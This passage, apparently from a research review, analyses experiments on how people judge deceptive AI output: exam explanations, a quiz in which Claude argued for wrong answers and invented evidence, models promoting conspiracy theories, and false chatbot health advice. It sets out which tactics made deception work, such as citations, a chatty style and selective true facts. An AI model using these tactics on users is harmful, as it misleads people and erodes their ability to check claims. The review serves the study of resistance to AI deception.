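| The explanation | 65.0%, 64.5% | 4.53 | 4.59 | −0.06 |
| Prior knowledge | 19.9%, 24.6% | 4.47 | 5.76 | −1.29 |
| Attitude to AI | 14.4%, 10.6% | 4.03 | 3.98 | +0.05 |

People who relied on the explanation trusted wrong answers as much as right ones, so the explanations apparently did not help them tell whether an answer was correct. People who relied on their own knowledge did much better, but participants cited their own knowledge for only about a fifth of the wrong answers.

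Even these people rated wrong answers 4.47 on average, above the middle of the scale. The survey's wording helps to explain why. The option that Fan and colleagues count as prior knowledge read "I am confident in the answer, regardless of the explanation". People could choose it whether they knew that the AI was wrong or mistakenly believed that it was right, so the average probably combines some very low ratings with some high ones.

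The comparison also doesn't prove that relying on explanations makes people worse at judging answers. People chose their own reasons, and those who didn't know an answer would tend to rely on the explanation because they had little else to go on. A breakdown of the reasons by subject would show whether the large gap for history questions is due to people who knew the answers.

Education gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. The trust gap was −0.26 for people with a high-school diploma and −0.19 for those with some college education or an associate degree, compared with −0.56 for people with a bachelor's degree and −0.59 for those with a master's. But the effects of education and age are hard to separate, because many of the people with some college education were probably current students. People aged 18 to 24 had a gap of only −0.14, while all the older groups had gaps of about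 half a point or more.

### Whether the comparison is fair

The trust gap is most informative when some people see a question with a right answer and others see the same question with a wrong one. Fan and colleagues define the gap this way for each question and say that they kept the content of the tasks the same. However, the averages for each subject pool all the ratings. Right answers made up about 28 per cent of the ratings in four of the subjects, but 16 per cent in mathematics and in law. If the questions shown with right answers were easier or harder than the others, the gap would partly reflect that. The uneven shares alone do not explain the pattern, because history had about the same share of right answers as health and business.

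It is also unclear how similar the honest and deceptive explanations were. The honest explanation has no special framing in the formula for the trust gap, but both kinds follow the same template in the description of the experiment. If the honest explanations were plainer, a health reader may have trusted a wrong answer more because it came with a textbook reference that the right answer lacked. References to outside sources raised trust in nearly every subject, so such a difference in framing could have contributed to the positive gaps in health and business.

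MMLU's answer key contains mistakes, and some subjects have more than others. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues checked 100 questions from each subject and found problems in 57 per cent of those on virology. The rate was above 10 per cent in professional law, business ethics and formal logic, and they estimate 6.49 per cent for the whole test. Some of the problems are unclear wording, but others are wrong answers in the key, so a few of the AI's "wrong" answers may have been right. If trust depends only on whether an answer is truly right, the effect on the gap is simple:

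measured gap = true gap × (1 − share of "wrong" answers that are right − share of "right" answers that are wrong)

If the true gap were −1.0 and 5 per cent of each kind were mislabelled, the measured gap would be −0.9. Mistakes in the key therefore move the measured gap towards zero. They could turn a negative gap into a positive one only if the two mislabelled shares added up to more than 100 per cent. Virology is also only one of several MMLU subjects on biology and health.

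The tests for individual subjects treat repeated ratings by the same person as independent. Some people trust the AI more than others whatever it tells them, and by the paper's figures these differences make up about a quarter of the variation in trust. Ignoring them makes a single average, such as the 5.10 for health, look more precise than it is. The gap between trust in right and wrong answers is affected less, because a trusting person raises both averages. On hard questions, for example, the p-value was 0.016 when the analysis treated the ratings as independent and 0.009 when it allowed for repeated ratings. But people also differ in how well they tell right from wrong answers, and this does not cancel out in the gap. The published p-values for the subjects may therefore be somewhat too small, though they are low enough that the main contrast should hold.

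Repeated use of the same questions could matter more, as it did with Danry and colleagues' small set of headlines. The paper does not give the number of questions in each subject, so suppose, for illustration, that a subject had ten and that trust in wrong answers typically varied by 0.8 points from one question to another. The choice of questions alone would then add a standard error of 0.8 ÷ √10 ≈ 0.25 to the subject's average, more than twice the standard error of the health gap. A difference of more than a point between health and history would still be hard to explain by chance, but the gap of +0.34 for health could easily depend on which health questions the researchers used.

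Three wrong answers out of four is also far more than most people would meet in ordinary use. Average trust fell from about 4.9 at the start of the session to 4.5 at the end, and it fell further after a run of answers that a participant had distrusted. This decline should not favour one subject over another, because the questions were in random order, but it suggests that people would trust an AI more if it was usually right and lied only occasionally.

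The positive gaps in health and business show that people could not recognise the wrong answers, but it is unclear how much the explanations contributed, because there was no condition in which people saw an answer without an explanation. People shown only "the answer is B" might have trusted it just as much, as Danry and colleagues' results for trivia suggest.

Fan and colleagues asked people how much they trusted the explanation. They did not ask which answer people would choose or record people's own answers before showing them the AI's, so the ratings do not show whether people believed the AI's answer either. A reader could give a well-written explanation a 5 and still pick a different option in the exam. Palod and colleagues measured belief and trust separately, by asking participants both whether the AI's answer to each exam problem was correct and how much they trusted it.

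## Quiz questions and conspiracy theories in live conversation

The experiments on headlines, trivia and exam questions showed people a fixed piece of text. In a live conversation, an AI can also answer questions and respond to doubts. Two groups of researchers have tested such conversations, one with quiz questions and the other with conspiracy theories. In the quiz, an AI changed a larger share of the answers open to change when it argued for the truth than when it deceived. With conspiracy theories, most models moved beliefs about as far in the false direction as in the true one. This difference may be due less to the topics than to the participants, since many quiz takers already knew the answers, while the conspiracy experiments accepted only people who were unsure.

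### A quiz with a persuader

For *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,242 Americans online. Of these, 354 acted as persuaders and 888 took a quiz of ten two-option questions. Among the quiz takers, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader and 354 chatted with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right option or the wrong one. Claude's instructions described the task as a consensual role-playing game in which lying was acceptable.

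The questions came from three sets of 18. The trivia set had true-or-false statements, such as one that venison is ox meat. The "illusion" set paired each right answer with an invented one. For example, the options for the first person on the moon were Neil Armstrong and Lassie Armstrong. The forecasting set asked about events two weeks ahead, such as whether Tesla's share price would be higher.

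Everyone earned £5, and the most accurate quiz takers and most successful human persuaders earned another £10. Quiz takers knew that their partner could be a person or an AI and might not be helpful. They had up to three minutes per question and were not allowed to search the web, so they had only their own memory to check answers against.

Asking the AI for evidence helped little. One quiz taker asked Claude which historical documents showed that Luther was the German reformer's first name. Claude cited a monastery register in Erfurt that supposedly listed him as "Brother Luther". The question was sensible, but the answer was another claim that the quiz taker could not check.

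### Answers people would have given anyway

Liu and colleagues mainly measured compliance, the share of answers that matched the option the persuader argued for. Compliance with Claude was 88.61 per cent when it argued for the truth and 45.67 per cent when it deceived. Compliance with human persuaders was 85.13 and 35.36 per cent, respectively.

Claude therefore looks almost twice as persuasive when honest, but compliance includes answers that people would have given without any persuasion. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2 per cent right. A persuader with no influence at all would therefore have had a compliance of about 70 per cent when honest and 30 per cent when deceptive. To see what persuasion changed, one has to compare accuracy with that of the people who worked alone:

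| Persuader | Accuracy with honest persuasion | Shift from 70.2% | Accuracy with deceptive persuasion | Shift from 70.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 82.4% | +12.2 points | 55.1% | −15.1 points |
| Human | 78.0% | +7.8 points | 62.4% | −7.8 points |

The apparent advantage for truth disappears. Claude produces a shift 2.9 points larger when it is deceptive than when it is honest, although that difference is less than one standard error by a rough calculation from the published figures.

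The two shifts did not have the same room, however. Honest persuasion could correct only the 29.8 per cent of answers that would have been wrong, while deception could overturn the 70.2 per cent that would have been right:

honest persuasion: 12.2 ÷ 29.8 = 41 per cent of the available answers

deceptive persuasion: 15.1 ÷ 70.2 = 22 per cent of the available answers

By this measure, people did resist deception. The same calculation for human persuaders gives 26 and 11 per cent. The shift in points better reflects how much damage deception does, while the share of available answers better reflects how well people resist it.

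A simple model, in which quiz takers either know an answer or guess, helps to explain both results. An accuracy of 70.2 per cent then means that they knew about 40 per cent of the answers and guessed the rest, getting half of those right. Because guesses are wrong as often as they are right, honest and deceptive arguments will shift guessers' accuracy by the same amount if guessers are equally open to both. Only deceptive arguments can change the answers of people who know. The extra 2.9 points would then be known answers that Claude argued people out of. That is about 7 per cent of all known answers, with a margin of error from none to almost a quarter of them.

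### Easy questions

The easiest questions give a less reassuring picture. As a check on their results, Liu and colleagues dropped the 12 questions that more than 90 per cent of solo quiz takers got right. Compliance with Claude's deception on the remaining 42 rose to 50.24 per cent. Every question was equally likely to appear in a quiz, so the figure for the 12 easy ones follows by subtraction:

(54 × 45.67 − 42 × 50.24) ÷ 12 ≈ 30 per cent

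Claude thus got people to answer about 30 per cent of these questions wrongly, though fewer than 10 per cent of people got them wrong alone. Guessing cannot account for all of these errors, so some people apparently gave up answers they knew. If fewer than 10 per cent were wrong alone, fewer than 20 per cent were guessing, and the error rate would have stayed below 20 per cent even if all of them had followed Claude.

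People complied with deceptive arguments an estimated 30 per cent of the time on easy questions and 50 per cent on the others, but deception reduced accuracy more on the easy questions, by at least 20 points compared with 10.9. The 30 per cent estimate could be off by several points, and many of the other questions were forecasts, where an argument meant to mislead sometimes turned out to be right. Still, being able to recall an answer reduced errors but did not make people immune to persuasion.

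### Trivia, illusions and forecasts

Liu and colleagues show accuracy for each type of question only in a chart without printed values, but they do give compliance for trivia and illusions combined. Forecasts made up a third of the average quiz, so readers can estimate compliance for forecasts too.

In a two-option quiz, honest and deceptive compliance also give the total effect of deception without any need for the solo results. Deceptive compliance is the share of people who chose the wrong option, so:

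total effect = honest compliance − (100 − deceptive compliance)

| Questions | Claude: honest, deceptive | Claude: total effect | Human: honest, deceptive | Human: total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 88.6%, 45.7% | 34 points | 85.1%, 35.4% | 20 points |
| Trivia and illusions | 94.0%, 40.0% | 34 points | 89.8%, 28.2% | 18 points |
| Forecasts (estimated) | 78%, 57% | 35 points | 76%, 50% | 26 points |

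Forecasts had no right answer yet, so Liu and colleagues counted the option that continued the recent trend as the honest one. People went along with Claude's deception on 57 per cent of forecasts, against 40 per cent of other questions. But the total effect was nearly the same, so Claude had no more influence over questions that nobody could check. Quiz takers knew less about the forecasts, but this may have been offset by Claude having less authority on them, since an AI can plausibly claim to know the name of Darwin's ship but not share prices two weeks ahead. This explanation is only a guess, because human persuaders did have more influence on forecasts.

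On trivia and illusions, the published figures are slightly inconsistent and imply a solo accuracy of about 77 to 82 per cent. Anywhere in that range, Claude's honest arguments corrected roughly 70 per cent of the answers that would have been wrong, and its deceptive ones overturned about a quarter of those that would have been right. Recognition may have helped the honest arguments. Someone who can't name Edvard Munch's famous painting may still remember *The Scream* once Claude describes it, but they can't remember the alternative, *The Ballet of the Swan*, because it was invented.

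Quiz takers also became more wary as the quiz went on. Compliance with Claude's deceptive arguments fell by about 1.6 points per question, with no clear decline for its honest ones. When people stayed at least 80 per cent confident in a right answer that Claude had argued against, their later compliance was 60.5 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent otherwise. No such difference appeared with human persuaders, which suggests that the gap doesn't just reflect better-informed people complying less. Being able to check one answer may therefore give people some protection on questions they can't check.

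People became overconfident despite this wariness. Those who talked to Claude were 78.9 per cent confident in their answers on average, compared with 66.5 per cent for those working alone. But the Claude group's accuracy across honest and deceptive persuasion was about 69 per cent, slightly below that of people working alone.

### The DeepSeek follow-up

In a second experiment with 559 new participants, Liu and colleagues used DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, and replaced the forecasts with 12 statements about conspiracies and 6 about finance. Half of the conspiracy statements were true, including one that tobacco companies hid evidence of the dangers of smoking. Participants who answered alone were right 75.3 per cent of the time. Honest persuasion raised accuracy by 8.3 percentage points, which was 34 per cent of the largest possible gain, and deception lowered it by 17.5 points, which was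 23 per cent of the largest possible loss.

The deceptive shift is about twice the honest one, but the figures should be treated with caution. On trivia and illusions, honest compliance and accuracy are the same by definition, yet Liu and colleagues report 89.75 per cent compliance and 85.4 per cent accuracy for the human persuaders they use as a comparison. An error of that size in DeepSeek's results would remove much of the gap between its two shifts. The follow-up could have compared conspiracy claims with trivia under the same rules and payments, but it again gives the separate results only in the chart.

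### Conspiracy theories

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Only those who answered between 25 and 75 could continue. An AI then argued for or against the theory, and the person rated it again. An automated fact-check classed 91 per cent of the theories as false and 2 per cent as true, so arguing for one was nearly always deceptive.

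| Model | Change after arguments for the theory | Change after arguments against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

In the first two experiments, the difference in effect between promoting and debunking conspiracy theories was well within the margin of error. The newer models changed people's beliefs more, but two were better at promoting the theories and one at debunking them. GPT-5.2, the fourth model in the last experiment, mostly argued against the theories even when instructed to promote them, which lowered belief by 14 points. Its result is therefore weak evidence of how well people resist deception.

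Adjusting for how far belief could move makes less difference here than in the quiz, because people started near the middle of the scale. Belief averaged 55 at the start of the first experiment, so it could rise by 45 points or fall by 55. The AI produced 30 per cent of the possible rise and 22 per cent of the possible fall, so truth had no advantage by this measure either.

On other measures, debunking did have more effect than promotion. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people shifted their belief by 40 points or more when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7 per cent when it argued for it. In the last experiment, people also wrote mock social media posts. Debunking cut the share willing to post in support of their theory by 23.9 percentage points. Claude and Grok each raised it by less than 9 points when they promoted the theory, and neither increase was statistically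 clear. People may be more willing to consider a dubious idea than to endorse it publicly.

Costello and colleagues had no group that discussed an unrelated subject. If ratings tended to drift up or down, the drift would have made the effect in one direction look stronger and the effect in the other look weaker. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) included such a group in experiments on the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and on the killing of Charlie Kirk. Debunking conversations lowered belief by about 7 points more than unrelated conversations did and about 6 points more than a static list of information did, so the list by itself had very little effect. Experiments with fixed text may therefore underestimate how much an AI can raise or lower belief in conversation.

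### Accurate claims and later corrections

In the first experiment, the AI made about 13 specific, checkable claims for its side in a median conversation of just over five minutes, or one every 24 seconds. When it promoted a conspiracy theory, about a quarter of its claims were false. Costello and colleagues conclude that people cannot check an AI's accuracy during a conversation.

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments reduced its power to promote the theories by almost two thirds, from 11.9 points to 4.6, and left debunking about as effective as before. In 14.8 per cent of the conversations, the model did not argue for the theory at all, and belief fell by an average of 14.4 points. The remaining conversations must then have raised belief by about 7.8 points:

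0.852 × 7.8 − 0.148 × 14.4 ≈ 4.5

Costello and colleagues attribute the reduction largely to the conversations in which the model did not comply. By this arithmetic, however, weaker arguments account for slightly more than half of it, since the effect in compliant conversations fell from 11.9 points to 7.8. The truth gained an advantage because the AI had less material to argue with, not because people had become better at spotting falsehoods.

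The 7.8 points also show that an AI can mislead without saying much that is false. It can pick out suggestive facts and leave out the context that would explain them. Checking each claim separately would not expose this, because most would pass.

Corrections worked well. After the AI had promoted a theory, the researchers told participants that it might have lied, and a second AI conversation rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. With standard GPT-4o, it fell by 15.4 points and ended 3.2 below. But the correction came immediately and combined a warning about the first AI with new arguments, so it is unclear which of the two lowered belief or how long the effect would last. The researchers also arranged the correction themselves, which a deceiver outside an experiment would not do.

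### Checkable and contestable claims

The two sets of experiments do not establish that truth has an advantage when claims are checkable, as in a quiz, but loses it when they are contestable, as with conspiracy theories. Costello and colleagues admitted only people who were unsure, which excluded those who already had a firm answer. In the simple model of the quiz, people with firm answers are the only reason that honest persuasion changes a larger share of the available answers than deception does. Without them, the model predicts equal shifts in both directions, which is roughly what happened with the conspiracy theories. The same pattern could therefore appear in both subjects if truth had little advantage among people who did not know the answer.

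The quiz and the conspiracy experiments differed in many other ways. Quiz takers could earn a bonus for accuracy and expected some bad advice. Claude wrote about 70 words per quiz question, while the models in the conspiracy experiments wrote between about 800 and 2,600 words per conversation. The quiz also measured answers, while the conspiracy experiments measured strength of belief.

At least some of the conspiracy theories could be checked against reliable sources. One participant, for example, was unsure whether the government spreads "chemtrails" to control behaviour. The participant's belief rose from 49 to 99 after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, then fell to 10 after the correction. Such claims were hard to check during a short conversation, and quiz takers, who were not allowed to search, faced much the same problem.

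The effect varied even among conspiracy theories. For the claim that the September 11 attacks were an inside job, the estimated gap in belief between people who heard arguments for it and people who heard arguments against it was 38.7 points. The gap was 18.3 points for the claim of a cover-up at Area 51, the secretive American air base. The attacks have a far larger public record, so having more evidence available did not by itself protect people. The larger record may have given the AI more material for both sides.

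## False health and science claims put to the public

A person who asks a chatbot about a rash cannot work out the answer independently, and few people know enough medicine to answer from memory. Still, in experiments with both true and false health advice, people usually find the false advice less credible. The difference shrinks when the errors are subtle, and an AI that keeps arguing can talk people out of a right answer about half the time. Looking up a claim helps some people, but many never do it.

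Ethical concerns may partly explain why so few experiments test false AI-generated claims about health and science. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) tested a misleading AI-written article about trickle-down economics. They avoided topics such as health because a false health claim could directly harm participants.

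### False advice from a chatbot

Liao and Sundar (2026), in *Chat but Verify*, had 477 people try what they believed was a new AI health assistant. Each person submitted one prompt from a prepared set, and the assistant replied with deliberately false information. One reply claimed that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. The assistant was either highly conversational or less so. It came with no verification feature, a small icon warning of possible errors, a button people could press to check the reply, or a button they had to press to continue.

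People found the false advice more credible when the assistant was more conversational. Liao and Sundar argue that a chatty style suppresses the common assumption that machines are mechanical and lack judgement. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that nearly half of the participants checked the information when they had the option. Trust fell only among people who pressed a button; the warning icon alone did not lower it.

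People who already doubted the reply had more reason to press the optional button, so their lower trust may have come before the check. The required button is a better test, because everyone assigned to it had to press it. But all 477 people received false advice, so the experiment can't show whether checking helped people recognise a falsehood or just made them more suspicious of the assistant. It also varied the assistant's manner but not the reasons it gave, so it doesn't measure the added effect of an explanation.

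Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*, gave 99 Polish students one of three dialogues, written by GPT-4, in which an AI advises a user on exercise and mental health. The accurate dialogue explained the benefits of exercise through known mechanisms, such as changes in serotonin. The moderately false one included claims that exercise "detoxifies the brain" and can replace psychotherapy for clinical depression. The extremely false one claimed that contracting muscles generate electromagnetic fields that realign nerve pathways.

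The students rated the accurate dialogue 5.30 out of 7 for credibility, the moderately false one 3.73 and the extreme one 3.36. They were clearly better at telling true from false than the people in Fan and colleagues' experiment, who trusted wrong answers to health exam questions slightly more than right ones. This is probably because the false claims in the dialogues conflicted more with common knowledge. Someone with no medical training can doubt that muscles realign nerves with electromagnetic fields, but may not know which way the epiglottis moves.

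The result is not very reassuring, though, because 4 is the middle of the scale, so the average student was only mildly sceptical of invented biology. Students' willingness to share the dialogue did not differ detectably between the three versions. Rządeczka and colleagues also found no significant difference in credibility between the two false dialogues, and suggest that people recognise pseudoscience as a category without judging how extreme it is. But with only 33 readers per dialogue, the margin of error on that comparison is about 0.7 points either way, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

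Students who were more willing to admit the limits of their health knowledge gave the two false dialogues lower ratings (correlations of −0.39 and −0.46), while the correlation for the accurate dialogue was close to zero. The researchers conclude that intellectual humility makes people doubt false claims but not accurate ones. The evidence for that difference is borderline, because by a rough calculation the correlation for the two false dialogues together is about 1.9 standard errors from the correlation for the accurate one.

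In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people 15 short chatbot replies about five common health complaints. Most participants were from Germany, Britain and Switzerland. An AI wrote the replies to the researchers' specifications, and five were deliberately wrong. The sample reply in the instructions names a likely cause and a remedy without arguing for either, so the experiment mostly tested assertions rather than explanations.

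| Complaint | Called the wrong advice accurate | Called the right advice accurate (average of two replies) |
|---|---|---|
| Headache with disturbed vision | 35.7% | 74.8% |
| Chest pain | 27.0% | 83.0% |
| Rash | 21.7% | 75.7% |
| Child with high fever | 17.4% | 68.3% |
| Heartburn | 11.3% | 74.3% |

On average, people accepted the wrong advice about 23 per cent of the time. They were neutral about it in another 19 per cent of ratings, so they failed to reject it about 42 per cent of the time. The study used only one wrong reply per complaint, which is too few to show that headaches are harder to judge than heartburn. Denecke and Gabarron decided for themselves which replies were wrong, without asking a clinician.

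The survey probably made the errors easier to spot than they would be for someone using a chatbot at home, who usually sees only one reply. Each participant saw two right replies and one wrong reply to each complaint, so a person who had just read sound advice about chest pain could notice that another reply contradicted it. Participants could also go back and change earlier ratings.

### Mistaken medical answers

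Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, studied answers that nobody had intended to be wrong. They had GPT-3 answer 150 questions that doctors had already answered on HealthTap, an online service for patients. One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema (air trapped under the skin). The doctor said no and described draining the air through a tube, while GPT-3 replied that surgery might help.

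Four physicians rated 44 per cent of the AI's answers as low in accuracy. In the main comparison, 96 members of the public each rated ten answers without knowing who had written them.

| Source of the answer | Judged valid | Trust (1 to 5) | Would follow the advice (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

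Many of the low-accuracy answers may have been vague or incomplete rather than false, so the 87 per cent does not measure how often people accepted wrong answers. An answer counted as low in accuracy even if one physician called it accurate and the other three said "maybe". The physicians also knew they were rating an AI's answers. When six others rated the AI's and the doctors' answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy.

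In the study, the public barely noticed a difference in quality that the physicians thought they saw. People also found the AI's answers much easier to understand than the doctors', which may partly explain why they preferred the AI's. Because every answer was a short written reply, the experiment can't separate the effect of the AI's reasons from the effect of its conclusion.

### COVID-19, climate change and prior beliefs

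Few people have a political stake in how heartburn is treated, but many have firm views on COVID-19 and climate change before they consult an AI. Those views could make them resist both true and false arguments.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged claims true or false, discussed each one with GPT-4o for three rounds, then judged it again. The researchers randomly assigned GPT-4o to argue the right or wrong side and gave it references to cite. When it argued the wrong side, its arguments were deceptive explanations. The study had no condition in which the AI labelled a claim true or false without explaining why.

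The published session counts make it possible to work out accuracy separately for honest and deceptive arguments:

| | All participants | Mainstream views | Sceptical views |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI argued for the right answer | 61.9% → 83.9% | 63.0% → 86.1% | 60.9% → 81.8% |
| AI argued for the wrong answer | 60.9% → 37.4% | 63.9% → 28.6% | 57.7% → 46.8% |
| Total effect of deception on final accuracy | 47 points | 58 points | 35 points |

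Honest arguments raised accuracy by 22 points and deceptive ones lowered it by about 24. As in the quiz with Claude, honest arguments changed a larger share of the answers they opposed. People gave up a wrong answer 75 per cent of the time when the AI argued against it, compared with 51 per cent for a right answer. The 47-point difference in accuracy between honest and deceptive arguments is larger than the 34 points in the quiz. The subject may not be the reason, because sessions on COVID-19 took about 11 minutes per claim, while quiz takers had at most three minutes per question.

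In the study by Rahman and colleagues, people adopted the AI's position in about 60 per cent of the sessions in which it disagreed with them. This suggests the opposite of their claim that disagreement often triggered resistance. Accuracy fell in those sessions mainly because people tended to be right at the start, so the AI was usually wrong when it disagreed with them.

Participants with mainstream views gave up 61 per cent of their right answers when the AI argued against them, while sceptics gave up 39 per cent. The two groups accepted corrections at similar rates. Perhaps people who generally trust scientific sources were more easily swayed by an AI that cited such sources, but the experiment did not test this. Many of the claims did not divide neatly along political lines. For instance, the claim that homemade cloth masks work less well than surgical ones is true but also fits with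 doubts about masks. Each group had only 34 people, who judged several claims each, so the difference between the groups is less certain than it would be if every session had involved a different person.

Confidence in a particular answer did make people harder to sway, about equally with true and false arguments. After a session with the single AI, people with low initial confidence changed 41 per cent of their right answers to wrong ones and 54 per cent of their wrong answers to right ones. Among people with high initial confidence, the figures were 27 and 42 per cent.

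In a separate condition, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides, and people's accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent. With a single AI that was right half the time, accuracy fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent. However, a debate always includes an argument for the right answer, which a deceiver would leave out.

Rahman and colleagues tested climate claims only on AI judges. The best comparison for human readers is an experiment that did not involve AI. In Nohlen's (2026) *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation*, 5,121 people in Germany, France, Ireland, Italy and Poland read true and false statements about climate change. The experiment tested seven persuasion techniques, including appeals to authority, name-calling and loaded language.

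Overall, the techniques backfired and reduced agreement, mainly with true statements. Appealing to authority and presenting a complex issue as a choice between two extremes both raised agreement with false statements relative to true ones. A technique could produce this result by making true statements less convincing while having little effect on false ones. Name-calling reduced agreement with both true and false statements.

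Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the techniques influenced people with extreme beliefs about climate change more than they influenced others. That seems to conflict with the COVID-19 results, in which confident people changed their answers less often. But the techniques mostly put readers off, so people with extreme beliefs may have reacted against them more strongly. Holding an extreme view is also different from being confident about one specific claim.

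### Why these claims are hard to resist

*Generative AI and health misinformation* (2026), a framework for health communication, proposes that false health claims from an AI are believable because the text is fluent, uses technical terms and sets out a clear chain of cause and effect. These reasons are plausible, but the health experiments have not isolated them. For example, Rządeczka and colleagues used a similar style and included mechanisms in all three dialogues. A direct test would present the same false claim with and without its supposed mechanism.

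Some evidence on whether reasons make an AI more persuasive comes from science puzzles. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, used 30 two-option questions, half of them about physics, and found that conversations with an AI were substantially more persuasive than a bare statement of which answer was correct. But a conversation also lets people ask questions and holds their attention for longer, so reasons may account for only part of the difference.

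In the same experiments, when participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed an AI with a record of good advice 67 per cent of the time and one with a record of bad advice 21 per cent of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the good adviser 38 per cent of the time and the bad one 48 per cent, so they did not learn to distrust the bad adviser. Health advice often comes without clear feedback too. A rash may clear up whether or not the advice was sound, and a person may never find out whether a claim about preventing cancer is true.

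Citations can make people trust an AI's answer more even when they are irrelevant to it. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rate how much they trusted each answer. Some answers had no citations and others had one or five, which were either relevant or picked at random from other people's questions. Random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones did, and five citations raised it no more than one.

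That experiment used ordinary answers on any subject, not planted falsehoods about health, so it shows that citations increase trust but not how much they increase trust in a false medical claim. Fan and colleagues' exam experiment comes closer to measuring this, since references to outside sources raised trust in nearly every exam subject.

The evidence that statistics have a similar effect is weaker. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave people documents with the names of the sources removed. In written comments, some participants treated statistics as a sign that a source was respectable, but the researchers did not compare documents with and without statistics.

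### Looking it up

Checking a health claim usually requires a source outside the conversation, and people often don't consult one. Ding and colleagues' participants could hover over a citation to see where it led, but they did so for fewer than 10 per cent of the answers that had citations. In an earlier question-answering experiment that Warren and colleagues describe, people clicked on a source 22 to 28 per cent of the time.

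People check much more when they are given the evidence and checking is part of the task. Warren and colleagues asked 208 people to assess an AI's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites, including one that a windmill can never produce as much energy as it took to build. The researchers selected the wrong verdicts from the model's own mistakes. Each verdict came with two evidence documents, and 64 per cent of participants opened both for every claim.

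Participants used the AI's verdict 73 per cent of the time when it was right and 36 per cent of the time when it was wrong. The type of explanation had no significant effect overall. People used 39.5 per cent of the wrong verdicts when the AI gave written reasons for them and 35.5 per cent when it gave only a verdict and a certainty score. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to measuring the added effect of an explanation, although it tested mistakes rather than deception.

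Explanations may still have discouraged people from checking the documents. Among people who saw only the verdict and score, 83 per cent opened all the documents, compared with 55 to 57 per cent of those who also got an explanation. Because everyone had access to the documents, it is unclear how much they protected people. The alternative to using a verdict was to "do more research", which a cautious person might choose without believing the AI was wrong.

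Ordinary web access seems to protect people less. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. Half of the answers were deliberately wrong. One, for example, named Asian elephants instead of bottlenose dolphins as the first non-primates to recognise themselves in a mirror. Participants could consult any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

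Some participants checked every answer and others checked none. Whether they checked depended mainly on what they already thought of chatbots, and less on the answer itself. As a result, many of the people who most needed to check did not. Participants also agreed more with a warmer chatbot when it was wrong, which fits Liao and Sundar's finding about conversational style. Participants earned 10 pence for each question they answered, so they had little reason to spend time checking, whereas a patient with a worrying symptom would have more.

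Yazan and colleagues also describe a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues on medical questions, in which participants could look things up. People with access to an AI checked other sources less often and answered less accurately overall than people without it. Among those with the AI, people who searched the web were less likely to agree blindly with it and answered more accurately.

A general warning does not replace checking the claims. In Spearing and colleagues' economics experiment, a specific rebuttal of the misleading article's claims reduced its influence, but ChatGPT's standard notice that it can make mistakes did not. Denecke and Gabarron found that disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people would seek a second opinion about medical advice, although the disclaimers' wording varied between replies.

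In five experiments by Aslett and colleagues (2024), cited by Yazan and colleagues, searching online made people 18 to 22 per cent more likely to rate false or misleading articles as true. People with lower digital literacy were especially likely to come across unreliable results. In Yazan and colleagues' own experiment, people who consulted a second AI were more accurate, but those who used a conventional web search were not. Participants chose their own sources, so this does not prove that a second AI is the better check. A second AI could also repeat the first one's mistake.

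## Mathematics, physics and chemistry problems

A mathematics problem contains everything needed to check its answer, while checking a health claim usually takes an outside source. This should make mathematics one of the safest subjects for someone reading a deceptive explanation, but many people can't or don't check. Fan and colleagues' participants trusted wrong mathematics answers about a point less than right ones. Results were less encouraging in experiments that asked people to judge answers, solve puzzles or find errors. High-school graduates did little better than guessing on hard exam problems, and many people accepted wrong answers to puzzles they could have checked quickly.

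### Three readers of one false step

Suppose an AI is asked to solve 5x − 3(x − 4) = 20 and gives this invented solution:

1. Multiply out the bracket: 5x − 3x − 12 = 20.
2. Collect the x terms: 2x − 12 = 20.
3. Add 12 to both sides: 2x = 32.
4. Divide both sides by 2: x = 16.

The first step is false, because −3 times −4 is +12, and the right answer is 4.

A reader who recomputes can skip the working and substitute 16 into the original equation. The left side comes to 80 − 36 = 44 instead of 20, so the answer is wrong. This check takes one line, but it doesn't show where the mistake is.

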